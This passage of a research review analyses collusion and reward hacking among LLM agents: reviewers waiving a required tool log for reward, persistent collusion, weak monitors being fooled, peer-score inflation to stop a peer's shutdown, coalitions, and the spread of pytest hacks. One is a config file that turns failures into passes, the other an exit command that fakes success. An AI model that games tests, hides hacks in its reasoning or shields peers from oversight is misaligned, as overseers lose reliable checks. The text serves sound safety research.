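4. Both agents learn their reward and whether each verdict was right. Each then writes a private reflection, which stays in its memory along with the earlier episodes.

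In step 3, an agent may accept its partner's work only on the basis of the partner's complete log of tool calls, which must not be altered or summarised. *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, gives the average length of a log as 5,289 characters. The five messages hold at most 1,000 characters in total, so the complete log never arrives and the rule permits only rejection.

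The reward does not depend on whether the agents follow the rule. The pair earns 10 points for each verdict that matches the facts, so rejecting correct work earns nothing. The instructions tell the agents to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, so the rule takes priority. An episode counts as collusive when both agents accept the work without the log.

### How agents come to waive the rule

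*PROVE* reports that 93.6% of the runs in the original study, which covered ten models, contained at least one collusive episode. According to Rzeczpospolita, 66% of all episodes were collusive, and collusion became the norm in 79% of cases. When *PROVE* rescored the published runs for ten of the fifty task sequences, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

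Shi and colleagues found three ways that agents came to collude, and Rzeczpospolita illustrates each with the model that used it most often. In 90% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's runs, the two agents negotiated openly and agreed to accept each other's work because the log would not fit. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually (62.5%) took the risk and earned the reward, and the other then lowered its standards too. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually (68%) concluded separately, without any discussion, that they should disregard the rule. One Qwen3.8 agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the instructions called for a rejection, then decided that they were only a guideline and that the reward depended on being accurate.

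An agent's shift to accepting work without the log is usually visible in its private reflections an episode before it affects a verdict. A typical agent rejects in the first episode, learns that its partner's work was correct, and writes itself a note about being less strict when the log is missing. In the published runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote such a note before they first accepted without the log. Among agents still rejecting, 63.8% accepted in the episode after writing such a note, compared with 11.4% after other reflections. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and zero. This doesn't prove that the notes cause the acceptances, since a model that is about to give in may simply write down its reasons first.

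### Why accepting pays

If the partner's work is correct with probability p, an agent without the log scores an average of 10p points from its verdict by accepting and 10(1 − p) by rejecting, so accepting scores higher whenever p is above one half. Qwen3.6-27B, the model studied in *PROVE*, solves about 87% of its tasks, so accepting scores an average of 8.7 points and rejecting scores 1.3.

Points from both verdicts go into a common reward, so a pair that always rejects averages 2.6 points per episode, a pair that always accepts averages 17.4, and a pair in which one agent always accepts and the other always rejects averages 10. An agent adds 7.4 points by switching from rejection to acceptance, whatever its partner does. Each agent therefore gains by changing alone, unlike the coder and tester with their 100 jobs, who gained only if both changed. This is why a pair can end up colluding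 without negotiating. In larger teams, a few members may also form a coalition at the expense of the rest.

One possible remedy is to keep rewarding accurate verdicts and add a penalty λ for the harm done by accepting faulty work. Suppose accepting earns +1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is faulty, while rejecting earns −1 if the work is correct and +1 if it is faulty. The average rewards are then

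Accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

Reject: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Rejecting comes out ahead only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.87 this is 1.48/0.13, or about 11.4. Accepting one faulty piece of work would have to cost more than twelve times what accepting a good one earns. The required penalty grows without limit as the agents improve:

| Partner is correct (p) | Penalty λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
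| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

Better agents make the problem worse because faulty work becomes rare. Each rejection without evidence is then more likely to be a mistake, and the penalty applies less often. A fixed λ doesn't work either. A penalty of 12 is just enough when the agents' success rate is 87%, but if training raises the rate to 88%, the threshold rises to 12.7 and accepting without the log becomes the better strategy again. Large penalties that seldom apply also make the training signal erratic, because a few unlucky episodes dominate it.

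The comparison between models supports this only loosely. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks of the ten models (91.5%) and colluded in 82% of episodes. But Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded most and solved only 83.5% of its tasks, while Gemma 4 31B colluded least and solved 86%. All ten models are far above the 50% success rate at which accepting becomes worthwhile, so other differences between them probably matter more than a few points of accuracy.

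Blockchains are shared ledgers whose participants check each other's computations, and their designers call a similar problem the *verifier's dilemma*. *It Takes Two* (2024) states a theorem that as the share of cheaters approaches zero, no bounded reward for catching one can make up for the effort of checking. If a check takes 1 unit of effort and 13% of the work is faulty, the reward for each catch has to exceed 7.7 units. If 1% is faulty, it has to exceed 100. One solution is to plant known errors, so that checking is worthwhile even when real errors are rare. This works on lazy reviewers as long as the reward for finding the planted errors covers the effort, but reviewers that act strategically or maliciously need further checks of their own. The reviewer in the game is in a worse position than the theorem describes, because it cannot check the log however much effort it makes.

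### What keeps collusion going

The calculation explains why collusion starts better than it explains why collusion continues. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran the same game with two rounds of messages instead of five, saved each pair's history at its second collusive episode, and then resumed those histories under different conditions, using 15 pairs for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

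| Change after collusion has formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance without the log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
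| Reward stops, both agents' memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 10-point penalty applies to every acceptance without the log, whether or not the work was correct, so accepting now earns 10p − 10 on average, while rejecting still earns 10(1 − p). Accepting this way therefore never has a higher average reward than rejecting, yet most pairs keep doing it. Pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any episode, so the reward is needed to start the behaviour. After that, the agents' own record of past acceptances and the reasons given for them seems to sustain it.

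The obvious intervention is therefore to limit the agents' memory. Rzeczpospolita reports that deleting it eliminated collusion in the original study. Cahyono found the same with a full wipe, but the effect of partial deletion varied by model. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost the past chat, while DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part was missing. In a small trial with five of the GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five. Agents with full memory colluded in 72% of episodes in both periods. But agents on long jobs need their memory to do the work.

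Replacing one of the two agents only partly solves the problem. When the reward had stopped, newcomers never accepted without the log, but the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, it did so in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run, whether one or both agents were new.

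These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the task. In a pilot with database searches and five GPT-6-Luna histories, telling the agents that the reward had stopped nearly ended collusion, which then occurred in 1 of 25 episodes.

### Rewarding the evidence

The method that *PROVE* proposes leaves the agents' memory and the game's feedback alone and changes what training reinforces. It scores each verdict by whether the partner's log had arrived:

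| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1 regardless of p, so no penalty needs adjusting as the agents improve. An agent that rejects everything also does badly, because it loses a point whenever it rejects correct work that came with a log. Obtaining the log is worthwhile for any agent that judges it correctly more than half the time.

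A program checks whether the log arrived. It removes the spaces from the true log, cuts the rest into 50-character pieces and looks for each piece in the partner's messages. At least 99% of the pieces must appear exactly. The program doesn't use a language model, so the agents cannot persuade it to accept a log that fails the check.

The other half of the method is credit assignment, the rule for deciding which of an agent's actions a reward should strengthen. The researchers started from a standard technique that runs the same tasks several times and compares the runs. Suppose in three of four runs an agent accepts without the log only in episode 3, and in the fourth it does so in episodes 2 and 3. The first three runs total −1 each and the fourth −2. If training gives each run a single score, it reinforces everything in the three better runs, including the unsupported acceptances in episode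 3.

PROVE instead compares each action with the corresponding action in the other runs. The fourth run's verdict in episode 2 now looks worse than the verdicts in the other three runs, so training discourages it and encourages the three rejections. The verdicts in episode 3 are all equally bad, so they have no effect on training. PROVE can therefore learn only from episodes in which at least one run behaves differently from the others.

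Each kind of action gets the reward for the outcome it influences:

- A verdict gets its own score from the table.
- A message gets the average score of both agents' verdicts, because it affects what each of them can verify.
- A reflection gets the score of the agent's next verdict.
- The steps an agent takes on its own task get +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if not.

The last item protects the agent's ability to do its job. The same weights produce both the work and the reviews, so training only the reviews can damage the work. After four rounds of training, task success fell from 85.8% to 80.8% without this item and rose to 86.7% with it. Agents colluded in 25.0% of episodes without it and 8.3% with it.

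### What the training changed

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each, some with the message limit and some in which the agents could send the whole log. They then tested it on ten unseen task sequences, each run for the full ten episodes. With the limit in place, collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. Task success across all test games went from 87.0% to 86.5%. This change was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval (−5.2 to +4.0 points) does not rule out a loss of a few points.

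The trained agents faced the same pressure as before, since about nine in ten of their rejections were still wrong by the game's standard. Because they rejected more often, they were told that a rejection was wrong 164 times, compared with 50 for the untrained agents. After such feedback, untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and 72% of those notes led to an acceptance in the next episode. Trained agents wrote such a note 32% of the time, and only 9% of those notes led to an acceptance.

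The effect also held when the rule was reworded and when messages were limited to 100 or 400 characters. Under these conditions, the trained model colluded in at most 1.7% of episodes, compared with 40% to 52% for the untrained model. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner still did so in 69%. One trained reviewer is therefore enough to prevent most joint approvals.

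Under the limit, a reviewer can obey the rule by rejecting everything. A harder test is whether training improves reviews when the log can be sent. The counts in the lower row of the table below follow from the percentages in *PROVE*, with 200 verdicts in each column.

| | Limit, before training | Limit, after training | No limit, before training | No limit, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
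| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Faulty submissions accepted | 21 of 26 | 1 of 26 | 18 of 26 | 15 of 28 |

Almost all of the improvement in stopping faulty work comes from the games where the trained model rejected nearly everything. In games where the log could be sent, trained reviewers still accepted about half of the faulty submissions. The figure of 33.0% for verdicts that accept without the log overstates how lax the trained model is, because more than a third of those verdicts followed a complete log in a slightly different text format that the program did not recognise. But the percentages also imply that trained reviewers had received the complete log, in the required form, for 7 of the 15 faulty submissions they accepted, compared with 11 of 18 before training.

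This may be because the reward table requires the evidence to arrive but doesn't require the reviewer to read it. An agent that has the log and accepts without reading it earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 on average, while a perfect reviewer earns 1. If the partner were correct 99% of the time, the two would earn 0.98 and 1. Rare errors therefore still weaken the incentive to review carefully, although they no longer make it profitable to break the rule.

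The method also requires a definite rule about what evidence a decision needs, and something outside the agents' control to confirm that the evidence arrived. "Approve the code only after the tests pass" is such a rule. A rule that asks for a convincing argument would not work, because another judge would have to decide whether the argument is convincing. The researchers suggest that in real deployments, signed tool outputs or logs that agents can add to but not edit could provide the confirmation. They have tested the method in only one game, on pairs of agents, with a single model. Using a separate judge with no stake in the result would remove the shared reward, but not the other weaknesses of judges.

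### Whether accepting a reliable partner is collusion

Arguably, none of this is reward hacking. A partner that is right 87% of the time deserves some trust, and accepting its work is usually correct. The rule requires more than the message channel can carry, so an agent that follows it repeatedly rejects good work. The agent also can't abstain or report that the log doesn't fit. Cahyono calls accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody can follow, and objects only when the habit persists.

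The agents' other behaviour doesn't suggest a general willingness to cheat. Rzeczpospolita reports that the collusion rate of Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero when Shi and colleagues rewarded acceptance instead of accurate verdicts. This suggests that the model waived the rule only when it could justify this as serving accuracy. In a test by Cahyono, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the log had arrived, and their partner would lose 10 points if they answered no. The colluding agents told the truth all 60 times. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for approval anyway, they accepted faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases.

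The objection is weak because a reviewer that approves everything is also right 87% of the time. An operator who is satisfied with that can skip the review. This may even be sensible for low-stakes work, since approving everything beats approving nothing as long as the harm from a faulty piece is less than about 6.7 times the benefit of a good one (0.87/0.13). But an operator who sets up a review wants to catch the other 13%, and the reviews were useless for that. With the message limit in place, the untrained Qwen agents accepted 21 of 26 faulty submissions (81%) and, by the same arithmetic, 124 of 174 correct ones (71%). With so few faulty submissions, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the summaries the agents exchanged helped them tell good work from bad.

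The impossible rule was not the only cause, because the untrained model still accepted work without the full log in 47.5% of verdicts in games where the agents could send it, or 35.0% ignoring differences in formatting and punctuation. But when Cahyono lifted the limit partway through and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. His planted faults may have been easier to spot than the mistakes agents make on their own.

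Whether this behaviour counts as collusion depends on what the designers want. If they only want accurate verdicts, the agents did their job well and the rule was a bad one. If they want the work checked, the agents hacked the reward, because their score rose as they stopped checking. The second reading fits better because the game's instructions put the rule above the reward. However, the word "collusion" suggests an agreement, which many of the pairs never made.

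Reviewers can also be lenient without any reward for it. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found models inflating a peer's performance scores when a low score would have led to the peer's shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect it. An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, also found that models protected their peers, but it did not reproduce the size of the effect. It found that models protected human employees facing dismissal about as much as they protected AI peers.

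## How a team's shared reward is divided, and what members then exploit

A team of agents that produces one result usually gets one score for it. Training needs a separate signal for each agent, so the designers have to decide how to turn the team's score into individual rewards. This is another case of credit assignment, which *PROVE* applied to single messages and verdicts, but here the credit is divided among the agents.

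Suppose three agents write a program together. The coder's work adds 12 points to the team's score and the tester's adds 6. A third agent can add another 6 by repairing the remaining faults, which takes effort worth 4 points. The repairs are worthwhile for the team because the points they add exceed the effort. But if the agents split the score equally, the repairs raise the third agent's share only from 6 to 8. It does better by doing nothing and collecting its 6 points, which is called *free riding*.

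Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows that when nobody can observe individual effort in a human team, no rule that pays out exactly what the team produces can make the efficient amount of effort every member's best choice. People can also free ride on machines they control. The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* describes simulations in which players could pay into a common pool that was multiplied and split equally. When players could set the behaviour of AI agents in their group, they evolved to make the agents contribute while contributing nothing themselves.

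### Paying each member for its own effect

A *difference reward* pays each agent for the change it makes to the team's score:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z is everything the team did, G(z) is the score for it, and "z without i" is the same work with agent i's contribution removed. If the third agent repairs the faults, the score is 24 with its work and 18 without, so it earns 6 points for an effort of 4, while it would earn nothing by staying idle.

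Suppose the score comes from a flawed judge. The third agent can write a persuasive report about how thoroughly the team tested its program. Writing it takes 3 points of effort and fixes nothing, but the judge adds 6 points for it, as many as for real repairs. The table shows the third agent's reward minus its effort.

| Third agent's choice | Equal share of true score | Difference reward, true score | Equal share of judge's score | Difference reward, judge's score |
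|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | **6** | 0 | **6** | 0 |
| Repairs the faults | 4 | **2** | 4 | 2 |
| Writes the report | 3 | −3 | 5 | **3** |

With equal shares, the third agent does best by staying idle under either score. With the difference reward, its best choice is repairs when G is the true objective and the report when G is the judge's score. The incentive to free ride had kept the agent from deceiving the judge as well as from doing useful work.

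In general, if the judge's score is the true score plus an error E, the difference reward becomes

[G(z) − G(z without i)] + [E(z) − E(z without i)]

The second bracket is the agent's own effect on the judge's error, and it counts toward the agent's reward as much as real work does. Errors that the agent doesn't affect cancel out. For example, if the judge overrates every program in a certain language, no single member gains from it.

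Difference rewards also handle some joint work badly. If two agents find the same fault, removing either one changes nothing, so neither earns anything for it. Difference rewards can also reward joint hacks. In the earlier example with 100 programming jobs, if the tester stops reading while the coder hacks, accepted jobs rise from 40 to 90. Measured against careful reading, the tester's difference reward is 50, although none of those 50 additional jobs is solved.

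A company has to divide a fixed amount of money, but a training reward is only a number, so designers can give every agent the full team score. In the example, this adds 18 points to each entry in the difference-reward columns and leaves the best choices unchanged, but it makes each agent's reward noisier. An idle agent gets a high reward whenever the coder happens to do well, and training then reinforces its idleness. These errors average out over many attempts, but they slow learning. The theory therefore suggests that difference rewards should help a team learn faster, including learning how to fool a judge, and it gives no reason to expect less hacking in the end.

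### A test with a weak monitor

Park's 2026 Stanford University course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, found the opposite. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own small set of trainable weights, discussed a coding problem in a chat that their instructions described as private, and then submitted a program. A weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the chat and the program and gave a score between 0 and 1. It never saw the tests, and its score was the only reward. A separate program ran the tests, but the results were not used in training.

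Park compared three ways of assigning credit. In the first, every agent received the full score. In the second, the monitor graded each agent separately. The third, *counterfactual credit*, replaced one agent's contribution with a newly generated one, had the monitor score the new result, and credited the agent with the difference between the two scores. This is a difference reward whose baseline is another contribution the agent might have made, rather than no contribution.

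After 240 training steps, the teams solved 50 problems from a different collection. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard errors for the gap.

| Rule | Programs that passed the tests | Monitor's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, full score to every agent | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, separate grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
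| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The difference between counterfactual credit and the other two team rules is too large to attribute easily to variation between runs. Park had expected separate grades to be worse than a shared score, but they were not. The results can't establish that teams hack more than a single agent.

The small gap is weaker evidence of honest work than it looks, because the monitor hardly distinguished between programs that passed and programs that failed. Across all the runs, it gave passing programs an average score of 0.73 and failing ones 0.61. One wrong program that missed overlapping matches in a text scored 0.8. With a monitor like this, the gap depends heavily on the pass rate. If those two averages held for every team, a team that passed 69% of the tests would have almost no gap (0.69 × 0.73 + 0.31 × 0.61 ≈ 0.69), because the monitor's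 low scores for passing programs would cancel out its high scores for failing ones.

Counterfactual credit also may not have optimised the monitor's score as hard as the other rules did. Under this rule, the team's score from the monitor fell on the test problems between steps 120 and 240, while its pass rate stayed at 0.60. Park describes an update that multiplies each agent's credit by an *advantage* shared by the whole team, which is positive if the attempt scored above the average for that problem and negative if it scored below. Counterfactual credit can be negative too. If the code follows this description literally, an agent that makes a bad attempt worse has its negative credit multiplied by a negative advantage. The result is positive, so training reinforces the mistake.

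A team may hack less because its rule for dividing reward discourages hacking, or only because the rule makes it worse at optimising the proxy. Comparing the trained teams with an untrained one on the test problems would help to separate these explanations, but Park reports no such comparison. The counterfactual team did learn something, since its pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, compared with 0.15 for the team with a shared score.

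Park also looked for free riding by replacing one trained agent in a team with the original model. The monitor's score changed by 0.03 or less in all three teams, which Park takes as a sign of little free riding. But replacing an agent that contributes nothing could also leave the score unchanged, so this test can't rule out free riding.

This unreviewed student project used one pair of models and one kind of task. Its results are a reason to test counterfactual credit more carefully, with an untrained baseline and a monitor that can distinguish working programs from broken ones. They don't overturn the argument that precise credit for a flawed score rewards whatever raises that score.

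### Groups that serve themselves inside a team

Dividing the reward correctly among individuals doesn't prevent some of them from acting as a group. To measure this, researchers need to know what the team would have achieved if everyone had cooperated. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gets this baseline by using tasks that are *distributed constraint optimisation problems*. Each agent controls certain choices, each with a finite list of options, and the team's objective F is a sum of functions that each depend on some of those choices. In one task, for example, agents for six software engineers each claim one job or none. The team gains when important jobs are finished and loses when an agent takes work it is bad at or when two agents claim the same job.

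Because the problems are small and explicit, the best joint solution x* is either known or easy to find by trying every combination. The team's *regret* is the value it loses compared with that solution:

regret = F(x*) − F(x)

Nakamura and colleagues call a group collusive if its choices cause regret of at least a threshold Δ while everyone else's choices are held at a baseline. Incompetence can also cause regret, so they compare each experimental result with a control.

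To see who benefits, they also calculate each agent's regret, which is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside the group minus the average inside it. If outsiders each missed 4 points and members each missed 1, the advantage is 3. Like a difference reward, regret is calculated with the other agents held fixed, but it compares an agent's choice with its best alternative instead of with the agent's absence.

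### Plans to collude and actual choices

The main experiment gave two agents a private channel without asking them to do anything improper. A language model rated their messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, the rating averaged 0.51 points higher than for teams without a private channel (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the effect on the agents' choices could be zero.

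The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce if the channel had no effect. Nakamura and colleagues chose one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, because it had shown a large increase, and reran it with 50 random starting conditions instead of 10. In the rerun, the advantage rose by 2.18 (95% interval 0.07 to 4.30). They present this result as exploratory because they chose the model after seeing its earlier results.

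Even the change in the messages could be innocent. In one private exchange, an agent claimed a task that suited its skills and suggested that the two agents avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. A private channel also gives agents more room to coordinate, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of secrecy.

When the instructions told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the coalition advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, and the collusion rating rose by at least one point in 15. But the agents still didn't reliably act on their plans, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Kimi-K2 agents discussed how to benefit themselves and then passed over better options that were still available. Letting them choose first did not help much, which suggests that they coordinated poorly rather than lacked opportunity. A monitor that reads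 only messages would therefore overstate the harm these agents do, but messages can reveal intentions that a monitor of choices alone would miss and that a more capable group might carry out.

### Objectives, persuasion and network shape

Nakamura and colleagues then varied the colluding agents' goals in a simulated hospital system, where agents schedule patients and one agent, the *provisioner*, supplies shared equipment. They instructed some groups to benefit themselves without visibly harming the team, some to benefit themselves whatever the harm, and others to damage the team even if they also harmed themselves.

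Groups that included the provisioner were more successful than groups made up only of hospital departments, which controlled fewer choices. When groups with the provisioner pursued their own benefit, they usually did better than the other agents, and normalised team regret was 0.04 to 0.09, about the same as for honest teams. An overseer who looked only at the team's score would have little reason to investigate. When these groups tried to cause damage, team regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3.

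The results for persuasion are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Colluding agents tried presenting bad options as helpful, claiming authority, or offering favours in return for concessions. The paper concludes that persuasion generally helped them, because at least one tactic reduced their regret in eight of nine combinations of model and network. But with three tactics, chance alone would produce at least one reduction in about eight of nine. Across all 27 combinations of tactic, model and network, regret fell in 13 and rose in 14, and each average comes from only five runs.

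In the worst failures, claims of authority and offers of favours raised the group's regret to 2.65 and 2.77 times its previous level, respectively, because the colluding agents all went for the same attractive job and collided. Misleading advice never raised it above about 1.4 times that level. Caution may have made misleading advice safer for the group, but the data don't establish that it worked better on average.

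To study network shape, the researchers used a meeting-scheduling task in which colluding agents spread false claims, such as that a colleague was away all week. In most networks, when all the colluders repeated one claim about one colleague, belief in it rose roughly in line with the number of colluders. Schedule quality changed less than belief did. When each colluder targeted a different colleague, belief often stayed low in networks where every agent could reach every other in one or two steps, because honest agents could check the claims with their neighbours. Schedule quality still fell more than it did with a single target.

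Making information public helped in two further tests. When a monitor used the team's public board to reveal private deals about who would take which job, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. When every agent could see an unalterable record of the colleague's real availability, belief in the false claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none.

None of these agents were trained during the experiments. The colluding agents followed instructions to pursue another objective, so the results show what such a group can achieve but provide little evidence about whether a shared reward would teach a team's members to collude.

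### Influencing what training reinforces

An agent that helps or obstructs its teammates during training can also affect which of their habits persist. Khoriaty and Riché (2026), in *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, argue that agents could use this to steer training. An agent that prefers a certain behaviour could help teammates when they display it, or hinder them when they don't. Attempts that include the behaviour would then succeed more often, so training would reinforce it even though the designers never rewarded it. They describe their argument as conceptual and speculative.

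One agent could train a habit into another by helping only when the habit appears. Suppose an agent shows some habit in half of its attempts and succeeds 50% of the time with or without it. A second agent then gives useful hints only on attempts that show the habit, which raises their success rate to 60%. The average becomes 55%, so attempts with the habit do 5 points better than average and the others 5 points worse. Training that compares attempts with the average will make the habit more common.

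The effect of hints depends on how often the habit already occurs. In a simple model of selection, a habit that appears in a share p of attempts spreads at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) times its advantage. The same hints are about 25 times less effective when the habit appears in 1% of attempts than when it appears in 50%, and they do nothing if it never occurs. Agents could therefore amplify existing behaviour much more easily than introduce new behaviour.

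Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related mechanism in small learning systems where agents could send each other rewards. This let them encourage cooperation by shaping each other's learning, but it also let some agents exploit others. Social sanction gaming doesn't require agents to send rewards, because helping with the task affects the reward indirectly. This indirect influence is less dependable, because help affects the reward only if it changes whether an attempt succeeds.

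This limits what agents can punish by refusing to cooperate. An agent that needs a colleague's data will suffer if the colleague refuses to share it, but one that can pass the check with a reward hack may need no help, in which case withholding help would not change its reward.

Agents sometimes try to sanction each other without being told to. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents mathematical conjectures to work on. Some found a way to cheat, and others responded by auditing false proofs, warning their peers and organising boycotts. This supports the assumption that agents can recognise a behaviour and react to it. To steer training, they would also have to react consistently over many attempts, and their reactions would have to affect the training rewards.

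Khoriaty and Riché argue that sanctioning a colleague might reduce an agent's reward only slightly, so training would do little to discourage it. They add that this depends on how the rewards are set up. If all members receive the team's score, an agent that hinders a colleague lowers its own reward too. A difference reward directly penalizes the agent for that harm. Sanctioning reduces an agent's reward least when each agent has its own reward and the sanctioned colleague's success doesn't affect that reward.

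If agents can affect one another's attempts, and training compares each attempt with the group's average, an agent that helps a rival lowers its own relative result. In a group of four, raising another attempt's score by 0.10 raises the average by 0.025 and lowers the helper's relative result by the same amount. Hindering a rival brings a corresponding gain, which is the same whether or not the rival has the disfavoured habit. Training would therefore encourage obstruction in general rather than the selective obstruction that the argument depends on.

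The effect can arise without any agent planning to influence training. Agents that respond better to a certain style of request would favour attempts written in that style, and training would spread it. Designers may want to use such pressure. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, consider norms backed by enforcement as a way to restrain agents whose competition harms everyone, such as marketing agents that post misleading content to win attention. To test the effect directly, one could train the same team twice, once with a member that helps selectively and once with a member that gives the same amount of help at random, and compare how common the favoured habit becomes.

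## How a reward hack passes from one agent to another

A reward hack can also spread through a team without any training, because agents read each other's code, notes and plans and can reuse a hack they find there. This is called *propagation*. Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke University tested it by training agents to hack, then showing those agents' work to fourteen models that had not been trained this way.

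### Building agents that hack

The researchers wanted *source agents* whose hacking came from training, because an agent that cheats on instruction shows little about what could happen by accident. They gave the models knowledge of the tricks in advance, much as a model might pick it up from public documentation about testing tools, and then let reinforcement learning do the rest:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 49,000 documents based on seven facts, such as that a submitted configuration file can make pytest report failures as passes. The documents described the tricks as misaligned behaviour that worries developers.
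2. Four open models continued their general training on most of these documents.
3. The models then trained on ordinary conversations, filtered to leave out any that mentioned the tricks.
4. Finally, they went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard competitive-programming problems. A submission that passed the leaky evaluator earned 4 points, and well-formatted reasoning earned up to 1 more.

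All four models learned to hack, although the documents had condemned the tricks, and the instructions during reinforcement learning never mentioned them. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a configuration file that rewrites failures as passes. Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the test run early with a success code, usually by writing a program that contained only the exit command. These two models became the source agents.

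The models' written reasoning often gave no sign of the hack. A judge model found that the reasoning hid or disguised the hack in 30% of Qwen's cases and all of Gemma's. A person who labelled 150 of the Qwen cases put the figure at 24%.

The models could probably still recognize these tricks as cheating. Hu and colleagues questioned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, after training it with instructions that called the tricks misaligned. It still identified them as reward hacks when asked about someone else's code. When asked about code it was considering writing itself, it more often claimed that the trick *prevented* reward hacking. This test covered only one small model, but it shows how a hack can come with an innocent explanation.

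A submission counts as a confirmed hack only if it contains a known trick, passes the leaky evaluator and fails the strict one. All three conditions are needed because a program may contain a trick that never runs, or may fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason. Hu and colleagues read 400 submissions that met all three conditions, and every one was a real hack. This makes false alarms unlikely but doesn't show how many hacks the criterion misses. It misses cases where an agent copies the trick into a program that also works, because that program passes both evaluators.

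### Copying from a colleague's code

The simplest route is imitation. Hu and colleagues told each target model that it was a software engineer on a team with a library of solutions that had passed the automated grader. The model saw three, five or ten passing submissions from a source agent, then wrote one solution to a different problem without feedback. Each model worked through 163 problems three times. The table gives the share of each model's submissions that were confirmed hacks.

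| Target model | Qwen source, 3 references | Qwen source, 10 references | Gemma source, 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
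| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The other six targets, all open models, never exceeded 1.1%. A 14-billion-parameter source led some much stronger models to hack in most of their submissions but had almost no effect on others.

The effect depended on the hacks, not just on reading a weak colleague's code. Hu and colleagues built control sources that had either read the documents or gone through reinforcement learning, but not both. These sources rarely passed the leaky evaluator, so the researchers let them make more attempts until they had enough passing work to show the targets. No target shown this work hacked in more than 2.1% of its submissions, and none hacked at all when the source had not read the documents.

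Training the source matters mainly because it puts hacks into the shared work. The researchers also tried untrained sources, which they told to use a trick and encourage other agents to adopt it. The untrained Gemma produced hacks about as often as the trained one, and its hacks spread about as well. The untrained Qwen rarely produced a working hack, so the other agents had little to copy.

The form of the hack probably explains much of the gap between the two trained sources. A configuration file looks like a reusable part of the test setup, while a bare command to stop the program looks unrelated to the problem. The instructions had also told the targets that pytest would automatically load any extra files they created. A target that added the configuration file may have thought it was standard for the team, as the planner did in the example with 100 programming jobs. This is less plausible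 for a strong model that reads a file that turns failed tests into passes, but the rates alone are not enough to determine what the targets understood.

### What a low copying rate means

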